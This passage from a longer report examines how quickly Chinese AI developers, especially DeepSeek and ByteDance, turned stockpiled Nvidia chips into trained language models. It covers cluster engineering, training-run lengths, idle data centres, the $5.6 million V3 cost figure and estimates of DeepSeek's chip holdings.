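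The formulas also leave out work that occupies the chips before the final run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help companies work out their duties under the EU's AI law, some of which depend on training compute. The Commission accepts estimates based on either formula if they are accurate to within 30%, and lets companies exclude exploratory research and some failed experiments. Excluding this work is reasonable for judging how capable a finished model might be, but it can keep a cluster busy for months, and all of that time counts towards the conversion time.

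### How long the largest runs take

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, training time doubles roughly every two years. The analysis defines "frontier" by training compute rather than capability, and covers 38 models that were among the five largest by that measure at publication. Epoch AI found slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year, across notable AI models of all kinds since 2010.

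Epoch's table of individual models suggests that much of the growth in training time came early. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 15 days to train in 2020. The six largest runs in the table, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, took between 89 and 104 days, with no clear increase over that period. Some Chinese runs were shorter. Kunlun trained Skywork-13B in 39 days, 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning in 30, and ByteDance completed a large run in 21. If a model took a year or more to appear after its chips arrived, a training run of one to three months explains only a small part of the wait.

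Epoch also argues that training runs cannot keep getting longer. Chips and training methods improve, so beyond a certain length a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch puts this limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit depends on an assumption about how developers plan. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared an earlier version of the model with past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's limits, but developers did not seem to plan as assumed, and they often trained on outdated hardware. This also affects the upper bound, because a long gap between a chip's launch and an AI model trained on it may only mean that the developer kept using old chips, which happens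 without export controls too.

### Which models the evidence misses

The bounding method works only if the developer discloses which chips it used, and many don't. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. It also notes that Epoch has this information for only 38% of the closed models (those the public cannot download) in its database of notable models.

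Even where there is evidence of the hardware used, it may be too vague to identify the chip. Ríos and colleagues treated references to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia chips. But CUDA runs on the A100, the H800 and the H20, which Nvidia sold to China at different times. Other clues are more specific. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), researchers used published code to infer which chips Chinese companies, including Tencent, had trained on.

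The missing models are unlikely to be a random sample. Companies that trained on smuggled chips have the strongest reason to keep quiet, so the documented cases probably lean towards models trained on chips stockpiled before the export controls. The documented cases also lean heavily towards DeepSeek. According to Erben and colleagues, of the companies that had built specialised reasoning models by 2025, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute use.

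If a company trains a model and abandons it, there is no release date from which to calculate a conversion time. Some successful models also stay private. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) lists this among the possible gaps in its data, because most of the largest models come from corporate laboratories that might not publish their results. An average based on released models therefore covers only projects that succeeded, and probably overstates what a new set of chips would produce.

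The date of the survey also affects the measured conversion time. Anyone counting H800 models in December 2023 would have missed the slower projects and could not have found a conversion time longer than nine months, because Nvidia had launched the chip only nine months earlier.

Model size also distorts conversion times, so they mean little without the model's size or capability. Training Skywork-13B took 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the invented company's 2,500 chips could perform in three days. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the same chips would take about 440 days. A small model released soon after a chip delivery, as several Chinese ones were in 2023, therefore doesn't show that the buyer could have produced a leading model as quickly.

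A company may use new chips to serve an existing chatbot, run experiments or train an earlier model before it starts the one that becomes famous. High-Flyer used AI for trading, so it had a use for its A100s long before DeepSeek released anything. Counting from delivery to a later model then includes months of other work, which overstates how long the company would have needed if it had put the new model first.

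## Turning delivered chips into a working cluster

A buyer who receives several thousand chips still has to install them in servers, connect the servers, adapt the software and remove faulty parts before one training job can run across all of them for weeks. The invented company in the earlier example did this in eight weeks. Chinese developers have published few dates for this stage, but engineers at two companies have described the work in detail. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) covers Fire-Flyer 2, the cluster of about 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer built in 2021 and DeepSeek later used. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers ByteDance's system for training on more than 10,000 chips at once. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains the software the company wrote for its H800s. All the performance figures are the companies' own.

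### Power, space and servers

Delivered chips sit unused until the building has enough electricity and cooling. Fire-Flyer 2 draws just over 3 megawatts, including its network and storage, or roughly 300 watts per A100.

Electricity was probably a smaller obstacle in China than in the United States. Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, told Fortune (2025) after touring the country's AI industry that building enough power for data centres was no longer in question there. She isn't an energy expert, and she spoke about two years after the stockpiled chips arrived, so her remark is only a rough guide to conditions in 2023.

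The choice of server affects almost every later step in building a cluster. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a card that plugs into an ordinary server and as a module for a special board that joins eight chips with fast links. High-Flyer chose the cards. In tests of matrix multiplication, its servers reached about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, at 60% of the price and power consumption. High-Flyer also fitted one network card per server, where Nvidia fitted nine.

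This design suited the models of 2021, many of which had fewer than a billion parameters and needed little communication between chips. Large language models needed much more communication. High-Flyer had left room in its servers for bridges that link pairs of neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s, and it added them later. Without that room, the company might have had to replace its servers before it could train language models efficiently.

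An and colleagues put the total cost of Fire-Flyer 2 at half that of an equivalent cluster of Nvidia servers. About two-thirds of the saving came from the servers and the rest from the network. However, the comparison assumes that the Nvidia cluster would have 1,320 network switches, while High-Flyer's had 122. So High-Flyer paid half the price for about 80% of the arithmetic speed and much less capacity to move data. Several dozen of its own developers wrote software that made up for part of that difference. An and colleagues say the software cost a fraction of what the servers did, but a buyer without such a team couldn't have saved as much.

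### The network between servers

Because the chips exchange corrections at every training step, data crosses the whole cluster thousands of times a day. The network is usually a tree of switches. Each server connects to a lower switch, and each lower switch connects to every upper one, so data can take many routes.

High-Flyer had about 1,250 servers with A100s and nearly 200 more for storage, but a two-layer tree of the switches it used could connect at most 800 servers. The company built two separate trees and joined them with a small number of links, rather than adding a third layer of switches to connect every server. This cut the cost of the network by 40%, but the scheduling software then had to limit jobs running across both trees to one at a time.

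ByteDance did build three layers of switches, with equal capacity up and down from each switch. Its network connections sometimes dropped for a few seconds, and the standard communication software timed out before they returned, which stopped the training job. ByteDance's engineers lengthened the timeout and traced the dropped connections to poor signal quality between network cards, cables and switches. Such faults are hard to find in advance because each cable may work nearly all the time.

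DeepSeek's H800 cluster has eight separate networks, one for each chip position in a server. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that this design could connect 16,384 chips. They write that DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", but don't elaborate. Export rules most likely limited the size of the cluster, since the network could have served eight times as many chips.

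An and colleagues, whose fault records run to March 2024, wrote that they were still considering a network of several parallel planes for their next generation of servers. DeepSeek trained V3 on a network of that general kind later that year. This weakly suggests that some of the network design was unfinished at least five months after H800 sales ended, although the chips may have been working on a simpler network in the meantime.

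### Storage and scheduling

Training also needs fast storage, because the chips continuously read text from it and the software regularly saves checkpoints to it. A checkpoint is a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can restart. Fire-Flyer 2's 180 storage servers hold 2,880 solid-state drives and can deliver 8 terabytes per second.

High-Flyer saved money by sending storage traffic over the same network as the traffic between chips, but the two interfered with each other. When many storage servers answered one request at once, they could jam the connection to the requesting server. High-Flyer wrote its own file system, in which the receiving server limits how many others may send to it at the same time. It also reserved separate lanes for each type of traffic. The network's standard method of congestion control had no settings that suited both types, so the engineers switched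 it off.

Each of the eight chips in a ByteDance server had its own program for loading text, although all eight needed the same text. ByteDance replaced the eight programs with one that loads the text into shared memory, and each chip copies what it needs from there.

Many researchers usually share a cluster, so their jobs have to be scheduled. High-Flyer's scheduling software can interrupt any job, save its state and resume it later, provided the researcher has written the code to allow this. An and colleagues credit it with 99% utilisation. That figure appears to measure how much of the cluster is occupied, not how close the chips come to their peak speed. Hundreds of small experiments could also keep a cluster fully occupied for a year without producing a large model.

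### Software that keeps the chips busy

Nvidia's free library for combining the chips' corrections worked badly on High-Flyer's servers, moving data between them at only 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s. After consulting engineers at Nvidia and AMD, High-Flyer found that the AMD processors in its servers lacked a feature that speeds up transfers between the A100s and the network card.

High-Flyer wrote a replacement called HFReduce. It copies the corrections from all eight A100s into the server's main memory, where the ordinary processor adds them up and sends a single total over the network. The A100s can keep calculating in the meantime. HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, and more than 10 GB/s after High-Flyer installed the bridges between cards. It halved the training time of an older image-recognition model compared with the standard software.

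Language models were harder to spread across the cluster. When High-Flyer went from 40 to 320 A100s for a model with 16 billion parameters, it got 93% of the ideal speedup. With 640 chips, 16 times the original number, it got 76%, which made the work about 12 times as fast. This was the largest language-model test An and colleagues reported, and it used about a fifteenth of the cluster.

ByteDance went much further. Its engineers started from Megatron-LM, a widely used free training program from Nvidia. This was already good software. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, had reached 52% of peak speed on 3,072 chips. But its utilisation fell as the cluster grew. Jiang and colleagues compared the two systems on a model with 175 billion parameters:

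| Chips | Utilisation, Megatron-LM | Utilisation, MegaScale | Days to train on 300 billion tokens, Megatron-LM | Days to train on 300 billion tokens, MegaScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 48.7% | 59.1% | 8.01 | 6.53 |
| 6,144 | 47.8% | 57.3% | 4.08 | 3.37 |
| 8,192 | 43.3% | 54.9% | 3.38 | 2.64 |
| 12,288 | 41.2% | 55.2% | 2.37 | 1.75 |

At the largest size, the cluster ran 1.34 times as fast with ByteDance's software as with Megatron-LM. Matching that speed with Megatron-LM would have taken about 4,200 more chips, even if utilisation had not fallen any further. The gain was valuable because ByteDance could no longer import A100s or A800s.

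Some of the improvement came from changing the model rather than from better handling of the hardware. In a separate test on 256 chips, ByteDance added its improvements one at a time and raised utilisation by 17.6 percentage points. Doing calculation and communication at the same time contributed 6.2 points, two changes to the model's design contributed 5.6, and a method that let the chips process more text per step contributed 3.0. A developer who wanted to keep the original model would have gained less. ByteDance tested these changes on a smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, and found that they did not noticeably harm learning.

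ByteDance also cut the time needed to start a job. With the standard software, connecting 2,048 chips to one another took about 17 minutes. The engineers cut this to under 5 seconds, and they could connect more than 10,000 chips in under 30 seconds. The saving matters mainly when engineers are testing a new cluster, because they restart their jobs repeatedly, whereas 17 minutes is a tiny part of a run that lasts several weeks.

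### Working around the H800's slower links

The H800's slower links were a particular problem for DeepSeek. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that requires especially heavy communication between chips. In most of its layers, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to 8 of 256 others. DeepSeek spread those 256 experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data has to travel to the right experts and back in each of those layers.

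DeepSeek estimated that communication took about as long as calculation. If a piece of work needs one second of each and the chip does them in turn, the work takes two seconds and the chip is idle for one of them. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets the chip calculate on one batch of text while the data for another batch is on its way. In the ideal case, the same work then takes one second. DualPipe needs some extra memory because the chips together have to hold two copies of the model's parameters.

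DeepSeek's second measure was to send each token to at most four servers. Links inside a server carry data roughly three times as fast as the network between servers, even on the H800. If two of a token's experts are in the same server, DeepSeek sends the data over the network once and copies it to both chips over the faster links. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were in eight different servers would need eight network transfers, so the limit halves the worst case. It also narrows the model's choice of experts, although four servers still hold 128 of them.

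Moving this data also takes up processing capacity. An H800 contains 132 small processors, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15%, to send, receive and forward data. It programmed them partly in a low-level language close to the chip's own instructions. Setting them aside still saves time. In the example above, the remaining 112 processors would finish the calculation in about 1.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds if calculation and communication took turns. DeepSeek has asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for communication.

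Finally, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, while most developers used 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles calculation speed, and it halves the amount of data the chips send to the experts. The danger is rounding error. When an H800 adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and in one of DeepSeek's tests this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also scales numbers in small groups, so that one unusually large value doesn't reduce the precision of thousands of others, and it keeps the most sensitive parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits.

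Not all of this work was a response to the export controls. ByteDance overlapped communication with calculation on older chips, and 8-bit training would save time on an H100 as well. Zhao and colleagues attribute only some of the choices to the H800's slower links. These include the limit on servers and the decision not to split single layers across several chips during training.

DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with V3 trained on standard software, so nobody outside the company can tell how much time these measures saved in total. A rough estimate from the reported GPU-hours puts utilisation at about a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is well below ByteDance's 55%, although the two models are too different for a close comparison. V3 was cheap to train mainly because it needs little arithmetic per token, about a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs, according to Zhao and colleagues.

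### Finding and repairing faults

A training job on 10,000 chips usually stops if one of them fails. ByteDance's largest published run, on more than 10,000 chips for several weeks, had to restart over 100 times. Its software repaired more than 90% of the faults without human help, in four steps:

1. A small program on every server sends regular status reports. If they stop or contain an error, the system pauses the whole job.
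2. All the servers run quick tests of their chips and connections.
3. The system removes any server that fails and adds a healthy spare.
4. Training resumes from the last checkpoint.

Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job made up the lost work within another 15. At 25 minutes each, 100 failures would take up about 42 hours, compared with more than 12 days if engineers had needed three hours to deal with each one by hand. ByteDance reports that the cluster spent over 90% of the run on useful training.

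Some faults only slow the job down. ByteDance found that identical jobs ran at different speeds, and could not at first explain why because every chip passed its individual test. Its engineers then built a tool to time each part of the calculation on every machine, and found that about 0.5% of the machines were slow and held up all the others. In another case, utilisation fell gradually during a run because the software performed routine tasks, such as clearing unused memory, at different moments on different machines, which left the rest waiting.

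High-Flyer recorded 12,970 error messages from its A100s in a year, of which only 57 were classed as uncorrectable chip failures. The largest group, 43%, came from the bridges that the company had added for language models, and many of the rest probably came from mistakes in researchers' own programs. The most troublesome errors produced no message, because some chips gave wrong results that their built-in checks missed, and the model then learned badly or stopped learning. In response, High-Flyer tests every server weekly. It also saves a checkpoint about every five minutes, so a crash destroys very little work.

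### Trial runs

A developer has to know that its new methods work before it commits a cluster to one model for weeks. DeepSeek tested each technique extensively on small models and briefly on large ones, then combined them all in a single full run. To test 8-bit arithmetic, it trained models with about 16 billion and 230 billion parameters on roughly a trillion tokens and compared them with 16-bit versions. The difference in prediction error stayed below 0.25%, within the normal variation between runs.

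These trials used little machine time. By the formula given earlier, the two versions of the larger model needed about 8% of the compute of V3's pretraining, or a few days on the same cluster. Writing and debugging the software beforehand probably took far longer, though DeepSeek gives no dates. The preparation seems to have helped, since V3 never learned so badly that DeepSeek had to return to an earlier checkpoint.

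### How long the work took

An and colleagues thank their coworkers for four years of designing, building and operating the cluster, but do not say how long each stage took. High-Flyer built the cluster in 2021, within about a year of the A100's launch, and had already learned from a smaller predecessor, Fire-Flyer 1. Much of the later time went into adapting the cluster to language models, which were not its original purpose.

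In September 2023, ByteDance had a working cluster of more than 10,000 chips from the A100's generation, but it was still building its large clusters of newer chips, the generation that includes the H800. That was six months after the H800's launch in March and a month before the US government barred its sale. Part of the delay was a wait for deliveries, because Nvidia was still increasing production. Measuring ByteDance's conversion time from the H800's launch would therefore overstate it by several months.

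Both companies could carry their software over from one cluster to the next. DeepSeek trained V3 with a framework its engineers had written from scratch, and ByteDance had gone through several cluster designs before MegaScale. A company with this experience has to solve only the problems that are new to the latest chip, while a first-time buyer has to solve all of them or rent capacity from someone who already has.

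### Data centres that stood idle

Many Chinese buyers in 2023 and 2024 were newcomers to AI data centres. MIT Technology Review (2025) described a real estate contractor, Xiao Li, who moved into the business in 2023, when traders were boasting of the restricted Nvidia chips they had secured. By early 2025 the market had weakened, and many new centres were empty.

According to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*, which summarises an investigation, local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024. Just over 150 were operating by early 2025, and up to 80% of the new computing resources were unused.

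The evidence that up to 80% of capacity is unused is weak. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces the figure to Chinese news outlets, while Xataka On's *The AI Infrastructure Boom Is Starting to Crack* cites the same investigation for a figure of "over half". None of the summaries explains whether "unused" means empty halls, unconnected chips or working clusters without customers. The investigation's sources were contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells GPU servers. They could describe their own projects well but could not measure unused capacity across the whole country.

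The number of centres is also hard to interpret because a launch may be little more than an announcement. The roughly 350 centres that were not operating could therefore have been unfinished, cancelled or never seriously planned.

These figures also don't measure how much of the pre-control stock went to waste. The summaries don't break down the idle capacity by type of chip, and many of the centres probably bought their chips after October 2023. Some of the chips in circulation were H100s that traders had smuggled in and sold for up to 200,000 yuan ($28,000) each. Subtracting 80% from the about 200,000 A800s and H800s that Chinese companies imported would therefore be a mistake. Tencent, Baidu and the other large buyers also had their own engineers and uses for the chips.

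One reason for the slump was that many owners had put their centres in remote areas with cheap power, too far from users for services that must respond quickly. Distance matters much less for training, but Xataka On points to the owners' lack of technical experience, and training a large model requires most of the engineering that High-Flyer and ByteDance spent years on. It also requires thousands of chips in one place, which hundreds of separate small centres can't provide. The owners had also built in a hurry, and market conditions then changed. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reports that many centres were out of date before they were fully running.

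Some of the chips may have been put to better use later. According to TechSpot, Li told MIT Technology Review that two projects he knew of were selling their surplus GPUs, though he saw few buyers.

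## DeepSeek, from 10,000 A100s to V3

DeepSeek had a working cluster and experienced engineers, which most of the new data-centre owners lacked. V3 still came out 14 to 21 months after DeepSeek's H800s arrived, though training it took only about 57 days. The company's papers show that it spent a good part of the remaining time on other models. The number of chips DeepSeek had is much less certain, but it makes little difference to the timing.

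### Two years of A100s and other work

High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, after experimenting with clusters of thousands of chips, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). It may have bought more before the August 2022 licence notice, since the *Financial Times* reported that it had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. In May 2023 the fund spun off DeepSeek and paid for it alone, because outside investors had little interest. DeepSeek released its first language models that November.

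Counting from the A100s, the conversion took 22 to 34 months, depending on when in 2021 the chips arrived. That is a poor guide to how fast a company can turn chips into a language model, because High-Flyer was doing other work for most of the period. It used AI for trading and had designed the cluster for small models. An and colleagues mention ResNet, which recognises images, and BERT, an early model for analysing text. Each A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory, which was plenty for such models but half as much as the later version of the chip.

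A lack of computing power doesn't explain the wait. The largest programming model DeepSeek released in November 2023 had 33 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 900,000 A100-hours at 40% utilisation. High-Flyer's largest published language-model test used 640 A100s, a fifteenth of its cluster. Those chips could have trained the model in about two months. High-Flyer could probably have trained such a model in 2022 if it had prepared the software and data.

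Once High-Flyer decided to build language models, the work went much faster, and DeepSeek made its first releases six months after its founding. It started with a running cluster and HAI-LLM, High-Flyer's training software, so a buyer with newly delivered chips would probably have needed longer. Six months may also understate how long DeepSeek took, because some of the work could have begun inside the hedge fund before the spin-off.

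### The models of November 2023

DeepSeek's first releases were DeepSeek-Coder, a series of models for writing computer code, and DeepSeek LLM, a general series. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes of the coding model, with 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 33 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained each from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code.

These were good models for their size but behind the frontier. On a standard set of short programming problems in eight languages, the 33-billion-parameter version solved 69%, compared with 65% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 77% for GPT-4. The gap was wider on 180 recent competition problems, where DeepSeek's model solved 28% and GPT-4 Turbo 41%. By the same formula, V3 later used about eight times as much compute as the largest Coder model.

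Guo and colleagues write that they used clusters of A100s and H800s, but they do not specify which chips trained which model. DeepSeek therefore had H800s running by January 2024, when the paper appeared, and quite possibly before the November release. If the Coder models were trained on H800s, DeepSeek released them at most eight months after Nvidia launched the chip. However, the models were small, so this is weak evidence of how long a model like V3 would take.

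The paper mentioned the H800 cluster a year before V3 made DeepSeek famous and foreign officials began to ask about its chips. The company is therefore less likely to have invented the H800s as a cover story for V3. It's still possible, because the ban on the H100 was already in force and gave the company a reason to hide any it had.

### From the H800s to V2 and V3

V2, a mixture-of-experts model like V3, followed in May 2024. DeepSeek trained it on H800s. In June the company released Coder-V2. According to *SolEval* (2025), a study that tests models on writing code, DeepSeek built it by continuing V2's pretraining on another 6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

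The table shows the results of the bounding method for each of these models and for R1, which followed in January 2025. The shortest times are based on the assumption that DeepSeek had all the chips it needed by 23 October 2023.

| Model | Release | Stated chips | Shortest time since H800 delivery | Longest time since H800 delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | November 2023 | A100s and H800s | Under 1 month | 8 months |
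| V2 | May 2024 | H800s | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Built on V2 | 8 months | 15 months |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 14 months | 21 months |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 512 H800s, after trials on A100s | 15 months | 22 months |

Some evidence supports the assumption about October 2023. After DeepSeek disclosed in 2025 that it had trained R1 on 512 H800s, Nvidia confirmed that those chips had arrived before the export restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Nvidia should know when it delivered them, though it had an interest in showing that it had followed the rules. The South China Morning Post also reported that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the ban.

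Nvidia's confirmation covers only a quarter of the chips DeepSeek used for V3. The other 1,536 may have come from the same deliveries, but DeepSeek could have bought some of them second-hand in 2024. In that case, the true conversion time would be shorter than 14 months.

If all the chips arrived legally, the true figure is probably nearer to 14 months than 21. Nvidia was still increasing H800 production in the summer of 2023, and its sales rose steeply in the last quarter before the deadline. A delivery of 2,000 H800s in March, when the chip launched, would have put a hedge fund ahead of nearly every large technology company in China.

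DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours for training. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the report's description of the hardware as "our own cluster with 2048 H800 GPUs". DeepSeek did not rent the chips, so the conversion time starts with their delivery. Dividing the GPU-hours by 2,048 gives 1,361 hours, or 57 days. Pretraining took 54 of these days, at 3.7 days per trillion tokens, and the later stages took less than three.

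The run therefore took 9% to 13% of the conversion time. DeepSeek must have started it by 30 October 2024 to release the model on 26 December. By then, at least a year had passed since the last legal delivery of H800s.

DeepSeek's GPU-hours are self-reported, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted whether they are reliable. The total is much smaller than the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, but it is plausible for a model of V3's design, since it implies that the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed, which is ordinary. Anyone can download V3 and check its number of parameters, so the number of training tokens is the main figure that outsiders must take on trust. Even if DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have taken less than four months, which is still less than half of the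 conversion time.

### What DeepSeek did with the rest of the time

A cluster of 2,048 H800s could provide 21.1 million GPU-hours in the 430 days between the end of H800 sales and the release of V3. The table shows roughly how DeepSeek could have used those hours if it had no other H800s. V2 was smaller than V3, so its pretraining is unlikely to have taken more GPU-hours than V3's. The estimate for Coder-V2 is V3's GPU-hours per token multiplied by the 6 trillion extra tokens.

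| Use of the cluster | GPU-hours (millions) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| V3, all stages | 2.8 | 13% |
| V2, pretraining | Up to 2.7 | Up to 13% |
| Coder-V2, further pretraining | About 1.1 | 5% |
| Large trial runs of 8-bit arithmetic | About 0.2 | 1% |
| Everything else | About 14.3 or more | 68% or more |

The last row includes smaller experiments, answering users' questions, repairs and idle time. DeepSeek has not published enough to separate them. SemiAnalysis reports that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared their chips and used them for trading, research, training and inference. But even with the smallest plausible stock of H800s, the known large runs used less than half of the machine time. DeepSeek could have trained V3 many months earlier if the only obstacle had been getting 57 days on the cluster.

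DeepSeek didn't have V3's design earlier. The technical report says V2 had thoroughly tested two of the main components: the arrangement of experts and a technique called multi-head latent attention. When a model writes an answer, it keeps a record in memory of every token so far, which becomes very large in a long conversation. Multi-head latent attention compresses this record by about 93%, according to Patel and colleagues, who report that the technique took a whole team several months to develop. Its main benefit is making a finished model much cheaper to run.

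V2 was thus both a product and a full-scale test for V3. By the shortest count, V2 came out 6.5 months into the 14, and V3 followed 7.5 months later. Since V3's run took less than two months, DeepSeek spent at least 5.5 months of that second period on other work, including preparation for the run and any final testing afterward. In that time it also trained Coder-V2 and produced V2.5, an updated version of V2.

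DeepSeek had to test further ideas for V3. One was a new way of spreading tokens evenly among the experts, so that no chips were overloaded while others sat idle. Another was to train the model to predict several tokens at each step, where most models learn to predict only the next one. DeepSeek also had to write and check its software for 8-bit arithmetic and for the H800's slower links. Each needed experiments, and a failed idea would have used weeks without appearing in the published model.

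The training text also had to grow, from 2 trillion tokens for each of the 2023 coding models to 14.8 trillion for V3. *DeepSeek-Coder* describes how Guo and colleagues prepared the text for the coding models. They collected public code from GitHub and discarded about two-thirds of it using simple rules, such as a limit on line length. They arranged the files in each project so that a file came after those it depended on. They then removed near-duplicate projects, code with errors, and anything that matched the problems they planned to use for testing. V3's text came from web pages and electronic books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, and it presumably needed cleaning on a larger scale. Ordinary processors can do most of this work, so data preparation can delay a model while the AI chips are free for other work.

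DeepSeek was also small. SemiAnalysis put its staff at about 150 in January 2025. A larger company could have had separate teams prepare V2 and V3 at the same time, although the V3 team would still have had to wait for V2's main results.

How long DeepSeek took to turn its H800s into a leading model depends on whether V2 or V3 is the end point. It took 6.5 to 13.5 months to produce V2, its first large and useful model from those chips. V3, which took 14 to 21 months, is the better end point for measuring how long DeepSeek needed to rival the best American models. Even V3 was not level with the newest American work. Patel and colleagues accept that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, but point out that GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, seven months earlier.

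### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known number about V3 is its reported training cost of $5.6 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying V3's 2,788,000 GPU-hours of training by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. The company owned the chips, so it didn't actually pay this amount to rent them.

DeepSeek itself said that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and test runs on the model's design, methods and data, as heise online's *DeepSeek* reported. Many news stories omitted this caveat. Patel and colleagues compare quoting the figure as the cost of V3 to quoting the cost of one part as the cost of a whole product. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying and running the servers.

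The $5.6 million figure therefore leaves out most of the time that the 57-day figure leaves out. At the rental price DeepSeek used, keeping 2,048 H800s for the minimum of 14 months would have cost about $42 million. That is a better estimate of what the company spent on these chips while developing V3, although it also used them to train V2 and Coder-V2 in that time. It excludes staff and the A100s. The Decoder reported that outside estimates of V3's cost ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, and this calculation is consistent with the lower end.

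A new entrant would therefore need far more than $5.6 million and two months to develop a model like V3. A company that already had DeepSeek's software, data and tested design, as well as 2,048 similar chips, could repeat the training run for about that much money in about that time.

### R1, 25 days later

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 from V3's base model, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, so it did not have to repeat pretraining, by far the most expensive stage.

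*DeepSeek-R1* describes two main steps. DeepSeek first gave the base model problems with answers that software could check, such as mathematics and programming problems, and adjusted its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. This took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or just over eight days. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on a difficult mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then went back to the base model and trained it on readable examples and further problems to produce R1. This took another 80 hours on the same chips.

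Including the production of examples, the work took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of V3's total. At $2 per hour, this is $294,000. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that is in addition to the roughly $6 million spent on the base model.

The step from V3 to R1 took longer than the 25 days between their releases. DeepSeek used R1-series models to improve V3's reasoning during post-training, according to a passage from its technical report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in his post on V3's release. Some version of R1 therefore existed before V3 came out, and the two projects overlapped. DeepSeek had also used its A100s to try its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. The final R1 runs needed only a quarter of the V3 cluster for less than two weeks.

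### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek used the 2,048 H800s for one training run, and they were only part of its stock. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were still in use, and the company may have had more H800s in other clusters.

In the most widely quoted estimate, published by SemiAnalysis at the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper-generation chips. They estimated that these included around 10,000 H800s and another 10,000 H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so would have to be mostly H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. They also mention orders for many more H20s, so it is not entirely clear how many of the 30,000 had arrived.

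News stories often treated the estimate as 50,000 H100s, which Patel and colleagues say is wrong. An H20 scores only about 15% as high as an H800 on arithmetic performance. By that measure, the 50,000 chips were equivalent to about 24,500 H800s. The H20s are better suited to answering users' questions than to training, but they could have helped V3 indirectly by freeing H800s for research.

No public document confirms the estimate. SemiAnalysis follows the chip industry closely and may well have good sources, but its detailed figures are part of a commercial product. It also put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, but any such sum depends on how many chips the company had, so it doesn't independently support the estimate.

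Some of the other evidence fits either a large stock or a small one. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of unlimited access to tens of thousands of GPUs. The A100s and the 2,048 H800s total about 12,000, so the boast suggests a larger stock, but recruiters have a reason to exaggerate. The estimate of 10,000 H800s is plausible for a company that had already bought 10,000 A100s. By Omdia's figures, buying that many would have made DeepSeek a smaller buyer than Alibaba or Baidu.

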